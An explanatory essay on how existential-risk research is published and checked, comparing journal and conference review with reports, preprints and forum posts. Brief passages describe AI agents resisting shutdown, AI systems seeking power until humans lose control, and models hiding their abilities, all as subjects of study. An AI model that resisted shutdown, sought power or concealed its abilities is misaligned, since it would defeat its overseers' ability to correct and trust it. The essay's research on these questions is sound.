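# Peer-Reviewed Publication versus Reports and Forum Posts in Existential-Risk Research

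## The institutions and the kinds of publication they use

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, which could happen even if some people survived, for example if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Institutions define the term slightly differently. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page defines it narrowly, as a risk that "threatens the existence of our entire species", while the university's *Existential risk* page about the same centre also includes the collapse of civilisation.

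University centers that study existential risk have mostly sought to publish journal articles and academic-press books, which go through peer review. An editor chooses experts to assess the manuscript, then decides whether to publish it. Independent organizations rely more on reports, preprints and posts on discussion sites. This work usually gets most of its outside criticism after publication, if it gets any.

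### Who studies existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to work on very large questions about civilisation, including extinction. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), ran from 2018 to July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. They aimed to publish in peer-reviewed journals because they wanted other academics to take up the same questions.

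Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dates from 2012. Its founders, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* entry, were the philosopher Huw Price, the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available.)

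The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than any of these and is not part of a university. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 under another name, and for years it worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. It now spends much of its effort telling the public and governments that AI development should stop. METR, also a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers might lose control of them. It is funded by donations and refuses funding from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models.

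### Seven kinds of publication

The journal article is the standard publication for university researchers. The journal's editor sends the manuscript to outside experts, called referees, and the author often revises it at least once before the editor accepts it. Conference papers go through a similar process on a fixed schedule, and the accepted papers appear together in the conference's proceedings. Many conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings with their own organisers and usually a lighter review.

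Academic presses send a book proposal or manuscript to outside scholars before committing to publish it, but trade publishers, which sell to the general public, normally do not. Of the five books on GPI's list, four are from Oxford University Press and one, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, is from the trade publisher Basic Books.

A working paper is a draft in an institute's own series, usually intended for a journal. A preprint is a complete paper that its authors post on a public server such as arXiv, before peer review or without it. A technical report looks similar to both, but the organization behind it considers it finished and usually doesn't plan to submit it to a journal. A forum post is an article on a public discussion site, where readers comment and vote. The main sites in this field are the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, a community blog that grew out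 of Yudkowsky's writings.

| Form | Who decides that it appears | Who checks it, and when | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | The journal's editor | Usually two or three outside experts, before publication | Rare; the journal issues a correction or retraction |
| Conference paper | The conference's program chairs | Several reviewers from the field, before the meeting | Rare in the proceedings; authors may update their preprint |
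| Academic-press book | The press's editors and academic board | Outside scholars, before printing | Only in a new printing or edition |
| Working paper | The institute that runs the series | Colleagues and seminar audiences, before and after release | Common, until a journal takes the paper |
| Preprint | The author, subject to light screening by the server | Readers, after posting | Yes, usually in numbered versions |
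| Technical report | The organization that produced it | Colleagues and any outsiders the organization asks, usually before release | Yes, if the organization issues a new version |
| Forum post | The author, or a moderator for some newcomers | Readers, after posting | At any time |

### Why machine learning uses conferences

Philosophers and economists build careers on journal articles, while researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, build them on papers at the leading conferences. GPI's list includes both a journal article and a conference paper by Elliott Thornley. "The Shutdown Problem", a philosophical treatment of why an AI agent might resist its operators turning it off, appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Thornley's machine-learning paper on the same problem, written with four co-authors, went to the Technical AI Safety Conference.

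Much of the reason is that conference reviewers have to finish by a fixed date. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the announcement for a workshop on the inner workings of neural networks, listed a paper deadline of 8 May and a decision date of 12 June, five weeks later. Main conferences take longer, but they also commit to a date. A journal editor has no such deadline and can ask for another round of revisions. That delay does little harm to an argument in population ethics, which will be just as sound or unsound in two years, but a measurement of the best available AI system may describe an obsolete model by then.

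Habit also affects where researchers publish, because hiring committees reward the kinds of publication their own field already respects. Young philosophers therefore have little reason to try a conference paper, just as young machine-learning researchers have little reason to wait for a journal.

### University reports and independent conference papers

The division between universities that publish in journals and independent organizations that publish reports holds only roughly. FHI, at Oxford, issued 26 numbered technical reports from 2008 until its last year. Some papers, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* page, were "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. But the series includes a roadmap for emulating a whole human brain in software, which the journalist Tom Ough calls influential in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity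 Institute*. It also includes a 2015 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord on how to define existential risk, the field's basic concept. Hilary Greaves of GPI, also at Oxford, published a paper on a closely related topic, "Concepts of Existential Catastrophe", in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024.

FHI published in journals, especially at the start. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director. Sandberg, who was one of them, recalls that members felt strongly constrained to write papers that were "academically legible". Some of this work was done more to satisfy grants than to address the institute's main questions. Outside faculty members also sat on the panels that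 appointed its staff, and they wanted to see output they could recognise. The pressure eased as money with fewer conditions arrived. When Cambridge describes CSER's influence, it singles out a report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers that its staff had at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul in July 2026, one of which won a best paper award. A workshop paper is a modest credential, though. A different workshop at the same conference, on neural networks, was "non-archival", which meant that it would take unpublished work at any stage, as well as papers that the main conference had already accepted. MIRI may have chosen its venue partly because there were few alternatives. Soder and Wei, who organised MIRI's workshop, complain in *Second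 Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that their subject has no "consistent, dedicated venue".

METR went further and published a paper in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences. The same research also appeared in other forms. METR's researchers timed skilled professionals on a set of 170 tasks, mostly software work, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they estimated a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

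METR first published this result on 19 March 2025 as a post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and a preprint with the same title. Readers could discuss it immediately, and a link to it on LessWrong drew 106 comments, according to LessWrong's *METR (org)* page. The EA Forum's *METR* page shows 16 more on that forum. A new preprint in May, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), already built on METR's numbers. The peer-reviewed version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), is in the NeurIPS proceedings for 2025.

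The title had gained the word "Software", which describes more narrowly what the tasks measure, and the headline figure had changed. The first preprint, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gave the leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a horizon of about 50 minutes. The conference version gives a newer model, o3, a horizon of about 110 minutes. Anyone who cites "the METR paper" for a number therefore needs to say which version they mean.

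The argument also continued after NeurIPS accepted the paper. METR reserves its *Notes* page for "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". Thomas Kwa used it in January 2026 to answer misreadings of the time horizon, and two months later Alexander Barry used it to examine how much the estimates depend on modelling choices. In October 2026 another preprint, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), fitted new statistical models to METR's public data and criticised the original plot.

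### Availability, checking and certification

The METR case helps separate three things that people tend to lump together as "publishing". The first is availability, which means putting the work where others can read it. METR did that in March 2025 without an editor's permission. The second is checking for mistakes, which METR's staff, forum commenters, conference reviewers and later statisticians all had a chance to do. The third is certification, a visible sign that qualified people have checked the work. For METR's paper, that sign is the name of the conference.

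When print was the main way to circulate a paper, journals made work available, checked it and certified it. Now any of these can easily happen without the others. Commenters can do excellent checking without certifying anything, because an outsider cannot tell which of 106 comments came from someone who understands the statistics. Conversely, a venue's name may reassure readers who have no idea how closely the reviewers looked. Disputes about journals and forums get muddled when one side means that journals are slow to make work available and the other hears a claim that nobody needs to check it.

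The founders of the Alignment Forum meant to do without a journal. They wrote there that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but that the internet made a forum seem better because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They also hoped that newcomers would learn the field by reading researchers' conversations as they happened. The team behind LessWrong announced a trial version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. The site replaced an older, narrower forum for technical work on AI safety.

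The design let a small group of between 50 and 100 members post without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong, where every Forum post also appeared and anyone could respond. Since August 2021 it has been easier for non-members to submit work directly, with a wait of perhaps a few days for a decision. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* explains that working professionally in alignment does not guarantee membership, and that several existing members should first be excited about a candidate's work. Unlike a journal, which certifies manuscripts, the Forum in effect certifies people. Members can post a hasty note as freely as the product of a year's research, and readers have to use votes and comments to tell them apart.

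That arrangement can work well among a hundred people who know one another's work, but it is less useful to a philosophy department or a ministry that has never heard of any of them. The field got a journal, the Alignment Journal, in October 2026.

The founders were plainly right about speed. "More comprehensive" was a guess about how much effort readers would volunteer, which can be roughly tested against the Forum's own figures. Before the launch, 34 invited researchers predicted that they would write a combined 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, or about three comments per post. Shortly before its third birthday, the Forum had about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, or four to five comments per post. A journal manuscript typically gets only two or three referees' reports, but a referee has agreed to read and judge the whole paper, while a comment may be a question about one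 line or the author's answer to it. The average also overstates the feedback that less popular posts get, because a popular one can draw a hundred comments. The founders' claim looks sound for work that many people want to argue about, but doubtful for other work.

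## How journal and conference review checks a paper

Referees judge a whole paper but do not check everything in it. They work mostly by reading what the author chose to send them, so they are much better at spotting a weak argument than a false number.

### From submission to decision

An editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a desk rejection. At this stage an editor can notice that a paper is off-topic, repeats a known result or has obvious flaws on its first page, and software can flag copied text. Conferences mostly use this stage to enforce their rules. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. The organisers removed papers that were too long, revealed their authors' names or broke some other rule, and 22,977 went on to reviewers (Verma,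 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Nobody has examined a paper's substance closely by then, and an editor who doesn't see why a paper's unfamiliar topic matters can reject it within minutes.

At a journal, the editor then writes to people who know the topic until one to three agree to referee the paper. Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, observe that this can amount to choosing the people who find it hardest to refuse. At a large conference, area chairs, who are also researchers, each find reviewers for a batch of papers and later recommend decisions. In 2021, NeurIPS had 708 area chairs and more than 8,000 reviewers.

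The choice of referees limits what the review can catch. If a paper combines a statistical model with claims about nuclear strategy, and all its referees are statisticians, nobody will test the claims about strategy. A referee may also be a competitor with reasons to keep the paper out. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) mentions self-serving behaviour by some reviewers among the system's problems.

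Referees review papers anonymously, and in many fields they don't know who the author is. A careful referee can find a step that doesn't follow, a statistical test that doesn't suit the data, earlier work the author missed, or a conclusion much broader than the evidence supports. Referees seldom rerun anything, since the author may not have supplied the raw data and code, and going through them could take days. By comparison, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, assume that a conference review takes three hours. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* criticizes journal review in general for rarely giving priority to accuracy, and journals for typically not requiring reporting transparent enough to check.

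Long proofs often go unchecked too. The 2021 NeurIPS review form, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reproduce in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, asked reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident", but also that "Math/other details were not carefully checked". *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, by Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022), describes an extreme case from pure mathematics. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof, about 500 pages long, of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians described possible flaws on blogs and in follow-up papers, and a journal accepted the work in 2020 while the dispute was still open. Writing a proof in a form that a computer can verify avoids this difficulty, but most arguments about existential risk can't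 be written that way.

Referees also tend to assume that the author is honest. Heesen and Bright quote a criminologist who studied scientific fraud and found that referees had detected almost none of it, since "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device".

If the reports are encouraging, a journal editor invites a revision. The author answers each point, and usually the same referees look again. Review probably does much of its good at this stage, when authors narrow a claim or add a missing test. But returning referees mainly check whether the author dealt with the original complaints, so they read new material less closely. Conferences limit this stage to a week or two of written discussion. Most scores stay the same, and nearly all of those that change go up. At the 2025 meeting of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, reviewers raised 30% of their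 ratings and lowered 1.5%, Arbuzov and colleagues report. Some reviewers presumably raised a rating because the author had cleared up a misunderstanding, but others may have found it easier to give way.

The editor or area chair then decides whether to accept the paper, weighing its importance as well as its correctness. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions in 2021, and many of the rest can't have contained a serious mistake, so rejection is weak evidence that a paper is wrong. Acceptance means that a few people with relevant knowledge found nothing disqualifying in the parts they examined.

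### How well referees recognise good work

The best evidence in referees' favour comes from economics. In *What Do Editors Maximize?* (2020), David Card and Stefano DellaVigna used anonymised records of nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. About half the papers had gone to at least two referees, who each gave a recommendation on a seven-step scale from "definitely reject" to "accept". Card and DellaVigna then looked up how many citations each paper later received, including those the journals had rejected.

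Papers that referees liked later received several times as many citations as papers they firmly wanted to reject. Card and DellaVigna still found this link after controlling for the editor's decision, which matters because publication in a famous journal brings readers by itself. Editors followed the referees' advice closely.

How much this proves depends on what citations measure. In the same data, authors who had already published a lot received more citations than less established authors whose papers referees had rated equally well. Either well-known authors are cited more than their papers deserve, or referees hold them to a higher standard. A follow-up by Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?*, found a similar gap, with women's papers receiving about 25% more citations than otherwise similar papers by men that had equally good referee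 reports. Citation counts alone don't establish which explanation is right in either case. Most people will suspect inflated citations for famous authors and an unfair standard for women, and both readings are plausible.

Citation counts also depend on the size of a field, since a paper on a popular topic has more potential citers. Researchers cite some papers as convenient summaries and others to criticize them. A report that persuaded a government to tighten laboratory safety might receive hardly any citations.

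Machine-learning reviewers look worse on a similar test. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared reviewers' scores from the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which they had chaired, with seven years of citations. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22, weak but real. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process identified poor papers well but did badly at identifying good ones.

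This conflicts with the economics result less than it seems to. Card and DellaVigna compared papers ranging from hopeless to excellent, while accepted NeurIPS papers have all passed the same bar. Any score predicts less well among candidates who all did well on it. Referees can probably tell a bad paper from a good one but have much more trouble ranking the good ones.

### How much depends on who reviews the paper

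NeurIPS has twice measured how much chance affects its reviews. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence took about a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each paper to two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's reviews. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment, but they split the reviewers anew for each duplicated paper and didn't tell the committees that a second copy existed. The 2014 experiment ended with 166 papers and the 2021 one with 882. The outcomes per 100 submissions were as follows.

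| Outcome per 100 submissions | 2014 | 2021 | Two lotteries at the 2021 acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 13 | 11 | 5 |
| Only one committee accepts | 26 | 23 | 35 |
| Neither committee accepts | 61 | 66 | 60 |

In the 2021 column, each committee accepted about 23 of every 100 papers, but only 11 papers were accepted by both. A paper that one committee accepted therefore had about an even chance of being rejected by the other. Two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 5 acceptances, and two perfectly consistent committees on all 23, so the actual agreement was about a third of the way from random to perfect.

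Rejections look more consistent. A paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. This is partly because most papers are rejected anyway, and partly because the 2021 chairs counted 118 papers as agreements when their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27% of the rest.

Afterwards, the 2021 chairs asked the people who had handled the disputed papers why the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, respondents called the paper a borderline case. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other had been right. A smaller group of cases matters more to anyone who relies on review to catch mistakes, because in these one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or a close predecessor that the other had missed.

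Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only 3 papers were picked by both.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the length of the reference list, and so agree perfectly but are useless. They estimate that about half the variation in reviewers' scores came from personal opinion, and they warn against trying to eliminate it. It is better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same ones, because then no type of paper, including those on unusual subjects, is rejected every time.

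Nobody seems to have repeated the NeurIPS experiment since 2021. Huang (2026) writes in *The Review Lottery* that the two NeurIPS trials remain the only direct measurements of how often two committees disagree, and tries to estimate the same rate from ICLR's public scores. In Huang's simulations, two committees disagree on 20 to 25% of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025. The method probably underestimates disagreement slightly, since it gave 22% when Huang tested it against the 27% measured at NeurIPS.

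Arbuzov and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result by modeling ICLR's first-round ratings. They count a paper as good if it would rank high with very many independent reviewers. In their model, a paper in the top tenth had a one-in-eight chance of rejection at the 2023 conference and a one-in-four chance at the 2027 conference, which was reviewed in autumn 2026. If the 2027 review were repeated, only 47% of the accepted papers would be accepted again.

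The two studies differ mainly in which scores they use. Huang used final scores, which reviewers set after reading one another's reports, and Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in final scores up to 2025 either. It is unclear whether the extra agreement after discussion reflects better judgement, but the 2021 experiment suggests that it mostly doesn't. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion within each committee hardly brought their scores closer together.

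### The load on reviewers in 2026

AAAI-26 had about twice as many submissions as the year before, from 75,000 different authors. The organisers tripled the program committee to 28,000 people, many of whom must have been new to reviewing. Each paper that passed the first screening got at least two human reviews, for a minimum of about 46,000 in total, and AAAI added one AI-written review per paper. Verma notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of this reviewing, nearly always unpaid.

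ICLR grew even faster. It reviewed 4,833 papers for 2023 and 40,458 for 2027. By early November 2026, the 2027 papers had received 125,048 first-round reviews, or about 188 years of full-time work at three hours per review. Each paper had about three reviews, down from about four in earlier years, and reviewers had four possible ratings instead of six. In the model of Arbuzov and colleagues, these two changes caused most of that year's damage to the review process because they left so many papers tied exactly at the cut-off.

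Going back to the old number of reviews would take about 50 more working years and raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%. That gain seems too small to justify the extra work. ICLR has also tried to limit the demand for reviews by capping submissions at twenty per author.

Philosophers have the same complaint on a smaller scale. *It takes a village to write a really good paper* (Copeland and Marin, 2024) opens with a February 2022 blog post about how the peer review system seemed to have "given up the ghost".

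### The argument for abolishing review before publication

The philosophers of science Heesen and Bright propose ending the review of papers before publication. In a shorter version of the argument, they point out that such review became central to science only in the middle of the twentieth century, and that Einstein was indignant when a journal sent one of his papers to a referee in 1936.

Heesen and Bright propose that authors put a paper in an open online archive as soon as they think it is ready, and that this count as publication. Referees would then review papers already in the archive, and journals would collect the best. Heesen and Bright judge the change by whether science would produce knowledge more efficiently, and consider other concerns, such as fairness, only where they affect knowledge.

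They begin with the gains. Other researchers could use a result at once instead of waiting for it or unknowingly repeating the work. Scientists could decide for themselves how much time to spend on reviewing. Libraries would save money, since by the estimates they cite it costs about £4,000 to publish and distribute a journal article and about $10 to keep a paper on arXiv. Careers would depend less on the quick verdict of two or three people and more on the whole field's judgment of the work over the years.

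Then they ask what science would lose. They argue that review filters out few papers, since almost any paper can get into some journal eventually. If review sorts papers at all, it does so by affecting which journal takes them. Yet they cite evidence that articles in high-ranking journals exaggerate their effects more, and are retracted more often, than articles in low-ranking ones. Referees also agree poorly with one another, which is further reason to doubt that review sorts papers well. They think losing its fraud detection would matter little, since review catches so little fraud, and they expect colleagues to go on giving each other advice out of curiosity and self-interest.

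Heesen and Bright can't dismiss two worries about abolishing peer review. Journalists and officials treat it as a guarantee, and without it famous authors might attract an even larger share of attention. But Heesen and Bright consider the evidence on both worries too thin to count for either side. They therefore conclude that every consideration either favours abolition or is neutral, so nobody has to decide how much reliability to give up for speed.

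That last step is the weak one, because a drawback that nobody has measured may still be large, though they are candid about the uncertainty. When a health ministry has to decide whether to act on a paper about engineered pandemics, a guarantee for outsiders could outweigh everything else on the list. Their case against sorting also fits poorly with the economics data. They prefer citations to journal prestige as a sign of a paper's value, and referees' recommendations predicted citations rather well.

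In the fullest published reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, Rowbottom (2022) argues that Heesen and Bright overlook the burden of switching systems, the ways in which review before publication can prevent bias, and the harm from publishing many more papers. The point about bias is strong because a referee can judge a manuscript without knowing who wrote it, but anonymity is hard to restore once a famous author has posted it under their own name. Many authors now post preprints before they submit, so journals have already lost part of this advantage. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat to the Effectiveness*, argues that review is effective at finding mistakes and that critics make too much of disagreement between referees. The NeurIPS survey gives this some support, since reviewers did find incorrect proofs that other reviewers of the same papers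 had missed.

The main question is probably how many people should review a paper. Arvan, Bright and Heesen use Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem to argue that a crowd of readers would sort papers better than a few referees. If each voter is right 60% of the time and votes independently, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and 75% in a group of eleven. Arvan and colleagues add that a crowd needn't mean more work in total, because public reviews would accumulate, whereas today a journal normally reviews a paper without the reports from journals that rejected it.

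The theorem is sound, but it helps only papers that attract many readers. Arvan and colleagues' own examples are a claimed proof of the abc conjecture and a physics paper called "An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything", both of which would have found readers anyway. They concede that the evidence for wider discussion is anecdotal, and that their argument would favour journals if open review produced fewer reviews per paper. Open review also weakens independence, since later commenters can see what earlier ones wrote. Existential-risk forums already depend on voluntary readers, an arrangement that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised.

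In *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students*, an August 2026 post on his blog, The Sooty Empiric, Bright still called review before publication a very bad way to pick out high-quality work. He also told students that, as things stand, not trying to get a paper through it can count against them.

### Referees who know half the subject

Most papers in economics or machine learning belong to a field whose researchers know both the usual methods and the usual problems. Work on existential risk often applies a method from an established field to a question that few people in that field have thought about. An editor may then find referees who know the method or the problem, but very few who know both.

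Checking Elliott Thornley's work on AI agents that might resist shutdown takes expertise from two fields. A decision theorist can check its theorems about preferences line by line. Machine-learning researchers are needed to judge whether training would give a neural network such preferences, but many of them have never had to assess a theorem of this kind. Thornley wrote separately for each audience, which gives each part competent readers but may leave nobody responsible for checking that the parts fit together.

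Referees who know only the method tend to judge only the method. They may ask for comparisons that don't matter to the question, or accept an assumption about the danger that specialists consider doubtful. Some will recommend rejection because they consider the whole subject speculative, which is a judgement about importance even if it looks like one about rigour.

Referees who know only the problem can miss a statistical error. There are also few of them, and they have often read the draft online and know who wrote it. They may have worked with the author or depend on the same funder. They are also likely to share the author's starting assumptions, which most need review by an outsider.

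An editor can try to get one referee for each half of the paper. A journal editor with a few papers a week can do this by hand, but a conference matching 40,000 papers with reviewers will find it much harder. Even when it works, each half has only one competent reader. Whole committees of machine-learning researchers review machine-learning papers at NeurIPS, and some still missed an incorrect proof.

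## How reports and posts are checked without a journal

Unlike journal papers, reports and forum posts can be published before anyone has reviewed them, with no guarantee that someone competent will read them later. Outside journals, existential-risk research is checked mostly in four ways: readers' comments and votes, a yearly retrospective review on LessWrong, reviews that a funder commissions, and outside assessments of AI companies' safety reports. These sometimes provide better critics than a journal would have found. But nobody is obliged to read forum posts closely, and when someone agrees to read a report closely, the organization behind the report usually controls what happens next.

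### Comments and votes

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers can vote a post up or down as soon as it appears. Each user has a "karma" score, a running total of other people's votes on their writing, and votes from users with high karma count for more. Both sites show recent high-scoring posts first, so the first few votes affect how many people see a post. Readers can also comment and vote on one another's comments. The author can reply or correct the post, but doesn't have to do either.

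A high score means that regular users of the site liked the post or thought it deserved attention, but a low score is harder to interpret. Michael Cohen, who studied for a doctorate at FHI, proved a theorem about a type of AI agent that, with one setting high enough, would not aim to kill everyone but would still reach human-level intelligence. A leading conference on AI theory accepted the paper. The Alignment Forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment, which Cohen took as a sign that the community did not care about rigorous work. A popular reply disputed parts of that account. An outsider cannot tell whether a few dozen experts read the paper and were unimpressed or hardly anyone opened it.

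Comments also tend to address whether a piece of work is worth doing more than whether its details are right. Alignment researchers drew this distinction while debating whether their field needed a review process. Journal referees put most of their effort into the details. Several participants thought that people on the forums mostly argue about whether the whole approach makes sense, often repeating disagreements that are years old. Rohin Shah, one of the participants, said he did give authors detailed feedback, but mostly on papers and in private. He said making it public would be perhaps ten times the work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds. Much of the field's best checking is therefore probably not public, and readers can't give a post credit for it.

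The Alignment Forum limits who can take part, and its rules have drawn complaints. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student in machine learning describes applying three times without getting a reply. A co-author who was a member posted their long review of research on the inner workings of neural networks on the Forum, but the student could not answer comments on it there. The two learned that people mostly became members by posting on LessWrong until somebody noticed them, but only after the co-author contacted a moderator privately. The student found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to join the Forum.

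A moderator apologised and promised to fix the fault that had kept a co-author from replying. The moderator also explained that the team used the "application" form to inform occasional rounds of invitations. They invited only people whose judgement they trusted, because members could promote other people's work from LessWrong. Researchers had told the moderators that they wouldn't join an open forum because they expected the discussion to be poor. The moderators had considered trial memberships but didn't have enough staff time to run them.

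This is a flawed check on research, though a reasonable way to run a good conversation, because members and moderators decide which outside criticism of members' work appears on the Forum. Criticism they don't promote stays visible on LessWrong, but readers who follow only the Forum won't see it. Outsiders whose comments aren't promoted also get no explanation, whereas even a harsh journal rejection usually comes with reasons. The Forum made submissions from non-members easier a few months after the complaint.

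### LessWrong's yearly review

Each December since 2019, LessWrong has asked its users to nominate posts from the previous calendar year that they still consider valuable. For the next few weeks, anyone can review a nominated post, and its author can respond or revise the post. Established users then vote with a limited number of points. Each extra step of support for the same post uses more points than the last, so a voter who strongly supports one post has to give up milder support for several others. LessWrong publishes the ranking and has printed some of the winning posts in books.

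The delay is useful because by then people know whether anyone built on the idea and whether its predictions came true. Journals have no such delayed review, so a referee has to guess at a paper's importance when it is new. The citation studies suggest that referees do this badly when the papers are all fairly good. But the delay also means that people may rely on a wrong calculation in a post for a year or more before the review starts.

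Shah doubted that extending the exercise to alignment research would catch many such errors. He argued that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, and that commenters often knew too little machine learning to judge a technical paper's details. Another participant objected that reviewers needn't be better than authors as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted the logic but still expected the reviews to find little. One of the review's defenders suggested that detailed checking was most useful soon after publication and that the big picture was easier to judge two years later. That seems right, and it means a retrospective vote can't replace a referee's detailed check.

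In 2021, the researchers Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to supply detailed feedback. They chose posts on the Alignment Forum, read them closely and published long reviews on the same site. One review covered Daniel Kokotajlo's thought experiment about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power. For the first two reviews, the three researchers asked authors what work they would like reviewed.

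A reader asked whether the reviewers would always get an author's permission first. A public review can be more painful than a referee's report because the author's friends will read it, and the reader worried that people would stop sharing unfinished ideas. The reviewers replied that anyone who publishes on an open forum should expect, and would probably welcome, a thoughtful review, but they agreed that they should at least warn authors first. Letting authors refuse may allow the weakest posts to escape review, but some authors will keep their drafts to themselves if they can't refuse. The project never became a regular service. The time it took was probably a bigger obstacle than hurt feelings, since three volunteers were doing work that a journal divides among hundreds of people.

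### Reviews that a funder commissions

A funder can solve the problem of effort by choosing reviewers and asking them for a full report. The best-known example concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He posted a draft in April 2021. It divides the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true:

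| Carlsmith's claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage | 65% |
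| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked a varied group of reviewers to assess the argument and give their own figures, then published the reviews in December 2021. The reviewers included Nate Soares of MIRI, David Thorstad (then at GPI), the philosopher of physics David Wallace, and two anonymous reviewers. Their estimates of the overall risk ranged from well over half to far below one in a thousand.

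A journal editor would probably have rejected the paper over such a spread, or asked for something less ambitious. Here the spread was the most informative result, because readers can look up which of the six claims a sceptic doubts, whereas a journal would normally have left these disagreements unpublished.

Carlsmith still did not have to change his argument in response to the reviews, which appeared more than seven months after the draft became public. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He may have had good reasons, but no editor had to decide whether he had answered his critics. Few reports are reviewed this way because somebody has to pay for it, although the Unjournal now arranges paid public reviews of work from many institutions.

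### Outside assessment of company reports

AI companies now write reports arguing that their own models are safe enough, but much of the evidence is confidential, so an ordinary referee who saw only the public version could check little of the argument. The company instead shows a fuller version to an outside organization, which writes an assessment and publishes it after the company has checked it for confidential material.

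The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden. The company also included a review by its own AI model, Claude, but this is not an outside check.

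In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove any passage or veto the whole review, but it removed nothing. METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method after Anthropic commented, but changed none of its conclusions.

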